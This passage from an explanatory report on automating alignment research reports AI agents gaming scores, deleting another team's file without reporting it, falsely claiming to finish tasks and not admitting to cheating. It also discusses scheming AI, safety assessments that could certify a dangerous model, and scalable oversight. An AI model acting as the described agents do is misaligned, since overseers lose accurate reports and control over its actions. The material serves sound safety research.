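A judge can also have a consistent bias. This does harm if the judge favours something other than quality, but not if the judge is equally generous to every result, because the ranking then stays the same. Suppose the judge likes confident write-ups, and this causes errors as large as the random ones above. If confidence is unrelated to quality, the winner is no worse than it was with random errors, but a second opinion from the same judge no longer helps, because it repeats the same error.

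The problem is worse if bad research tends to produce the most confident write-ups. If the correlation between confidence and quality is −0.6, the chosen result's true quality averages −0.2 when people choose from ten results and −0.4 when they choose from 1,000. They would do better to pick at random, and choosing from more results makes their choice worse.

### How often agents game their scores

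A score that agents can game is a biased measure, because it rewards gaming as well as good work. In Anthropic's first study, the agents gamed their scores in ways none of the researchers had predicted. When Wen and colleagues fixed some of the weaknesses in the scoring, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic detected and disqualified the gamed entries and concluded that people still need to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

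In the second study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Two thirds of these cases were attempts to get a luckier score by rerunning the same model. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was the method the study reported for a failure.

The true rate of cheating may be higher. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on whether an agent had cheated, and the agents were copies of the same model, so it could have missed any cheating it doesn't recognise. Chen and colleagues also point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

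Cheating rates vary widely between models. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and that Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times. Cheating includes more than tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

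| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

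Even the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, matters when a company makes thousands of attempts and keeps the best. About eight of every 1,000 attempts would be cheats. If successful cheating scores higher than honest work, those eight will be near the top of the leaderboard, where people look for good ideas. A monitor that catches 95% of cheats would still miss at least one of the eight about a third of the time.

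Agents may also cheat more on research than on ordinary tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. Both models are older than the best in Gray Swan's table. But an agent working on an unsolved alignment problem can't know whether it is able to solve it, so impossible tasks may be the better comparison.

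Asking agents whether they cheated isn't a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the institute's cheating rates for several older models on cybersecurity tasks, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each.

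### Errors that nobody intends

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could end in disaster even if no AI tries to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents, working with people, researches how to align the next. The work ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the agent, which starts work on its own successor.

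Such a plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case people at least know that they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and describe a failure that people would mistake for success:

1. Assessing safety involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.
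2. People who train agents on these tasks, or review their work, will therefore leave some systematic errors undetected.
3. Even when each piece of research is correct, the pieces share assumptions, and people may count them as more independent than they are.
4. Alignment can't rely on experience to expose such mistakes, because the developer may deploy a dangerous AI first.

The conclusion is that people could have a large, persuasive body of evidence that an AI is safe when it isn't.

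The first premise is about more than vagueness. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people get it right, so they can train an AI to do it. However, nobody can safely and directly check what an honesty test implies about a much more capable AI, so researchers have to judge how much the result means, and they can all make the same mistake.

Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. When people train an AI on their approval, they remove the errors they notice and leave the ones they miss, as with the biased judge above. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce far more work than people, so reviewers will feel pressure to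 hurry. Eventually, some arguments may be too hard for any human to follow.

An error in a measure can do more damage than an error in a single experiment. People chose the measures in both Anthropic studies, but agents may later design their own. A hidden flaw in one of those measures would affect all the research aimed at improving scores on it.

The third premise holds even if reviewers catch every individual mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AIs behave. To add invented numbers, suppose people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that an AI is scheming, and each paper doubles the odds that it isn't. If the papers were independent, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 against scheming, a risk of about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way. The risk is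 then about 5%, about fifty times higher, and ten more papers with the same assumption would barely reduce it.

The risk also accumulates with each generation. If each of ten handovers independently carried a 5% risk, the chance that at least one went wrong would be about 40%.

To avoid the problem, people could have an agent select a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but they would then have to trust its judgement about which papers matter. The connections between papers can also change. If a new AI learned to influence its own training, every result that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

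Bowkis and colleagues explain convincingly how an assessment could go wrong, but they don't estimate how often it would. Their least certain claim is that AI errors will be harder to find than human ones. Agents have some advantages here, because they can leave a complete record of their work. Wen and colleagues note that their agents recorded every failed experiment by default, whereas human researchers rarely publish theirs. In the second study, an AI monitor also rejected methods whose code didn't match the descriptions agents had written in advance. That makes it much harder to invent a justification afterwards, though it doesn't help if the approach rests on a mistaken idea.

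### Judging the research or the researcher

People consider more than the content of research when they decide whether to believe it. Carlsmith distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the work, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can check its claims, or can consider the authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews.

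Most judgements depend on both the work itself and what we know about its source. Suppose a murder suspect gives a detailed and consistent alibi. A detective may believe it partly because the story holds together, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented such a good one. A superintelligence could, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from one. Similarly, a manager reviewing code may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that an employee has hidden on purpose. The review is good enough only if the manager also has reason to trust the employee.

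Researchers usually have good evidence that their colleagues are trying to do good work. They have less evidence that an AI is, so they need to check its work more closely than a colleague's.

AI can help with that checking. People can divide a hard judgement into easier ones and have AIs help with each, or listen to two AIs argue opposite sides. They can also put a lot of effort into a few very careful judgements, then train an AI to imitate them with much less effort. These techniques are called *scalable oversight*.

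Carlsmith doesn't know how far methods such as dividing up a task and having AIs debate it can extend human judgement. He doubts that they would let a large team of ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory, and string theorists might be in the same position with research far beyond their own level. But he thinks people at first need to judge only the kind of research that the best human experts produce, which should be much easier. One difficulty is that human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good.

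Process-focused evaluation becomes more important when people can't judge the work well. They can study how an AI behaves across many tasks they can still check, and look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. If they could tell that it was trying its hardest to produce good research, they would have some reason to trust research they couldn't evaluate. But the AI could still make honest mistakes, which are the subject of Bowkis and colleagues' argument. A scheming AI could also behave well on the tasks people check.

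Bowkis and colleagues propose two remedies for undetected errors, roughly one for each of these kinds of evaluation, and they think both have serious gaps. One is scalable oversight, which can divide a safety assessment into smaller questions. This helps only if people can answer the smaller questions more reliably than the original one, and some remain hard, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one. Existing methods also assume that combining the answers is simple. In a debate, for instance, a single bad step may be enough to make an argument fail, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

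The other remedy is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. Researchers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty properly, the agent may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. Nobody can check directly whether the skill has carried over, because that would require a way to judge the harder task.

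Several of their proposals for further research would produce evidence fairly soon. One team could use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, while another team uses AI to help look for them. This would show which kinds of error people miss. Another proposal resembles Carlsmith's string theory experiment, in which AI would help non-experts judge work that normally takes an expert to judge.

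An agent could reduce the evidence people have to combine by designing a small set of new experiments that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new experiments alone. The better its predictions, the more of the original research the new experiments capture. People could check a few experiments much more carefully than thousands. However, both agents might share the assumptions behind the original work.

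*Preparing for Automated Alignment* outlines a similar test, in which safety researchers would unknowingly receive faulty AI work. If they missed fairly simple flaws, there would be little reason to expect them to catch subtle ones. The proposal's author doubts that the test works in its current form.

Chen and colleagues partly answer Bowkis and colleagues by arguing that fixing well-known alignment failures is comparatively safe to automate, because researchers can test a method against an objective benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. This is a good reason to start with such problems. But someone still has to decide what the benchmark results imply about a model in use, and Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. New or rare failures may have no benchmark. Others may appear only after an agent has worked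 for days, which would make each test slow and expensive.

Anthropic's more ambitious reply is that agents might find much better ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one, which was the problem in the first study. People could then use those methods to train agents to evaluate vaguer research that has no score. The methods would have to work on tasks very different from those in the study, and the evidence so far is mixed. Wen and colleagues tested two methods on other kinds of task, and one failed at programming.

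### When checking becomes the slowest step

Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. That is encouraging, but the agents had a score to show which solutions deserved attention. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

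Something similar is already happening in other sciences. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research (*AI in Science*, 2026). Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). Scientists also wanted more help verifying AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages.

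The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and a longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily bad if it contains better ones. Many of these scientists also need physical experiments, and AI helps less with those, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Alignment researchers can run most of their experiments on computers, so agents can speed up the testing too, and people would be left to decide which tests to believe.

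Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more scientific expertise. The work that takes the most expertise to check may therefore also need the most checking, and experts have the least time for it.

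In the earlier example of 1,000 results and a noisy score, however, a company could get most of the benefit of carefully checking every result by checking only the 50 with the highest scores. If experts who make no errors chose the best of those 50, its true quality would average about 3.0. The average would be 3.2 if they examined all 1,000, and 1.4 if the company just took the result with the highest score.

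This works much less well if the score has the harmful bias from the earlier example. The best of the 50 would then average about 2.0, slightly worse than the 2.2 that experts would get from 50 results chosen at random. Both calculations assume the experts are always right about the results they examine, but on the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, the experts would make systematic errors of their own.
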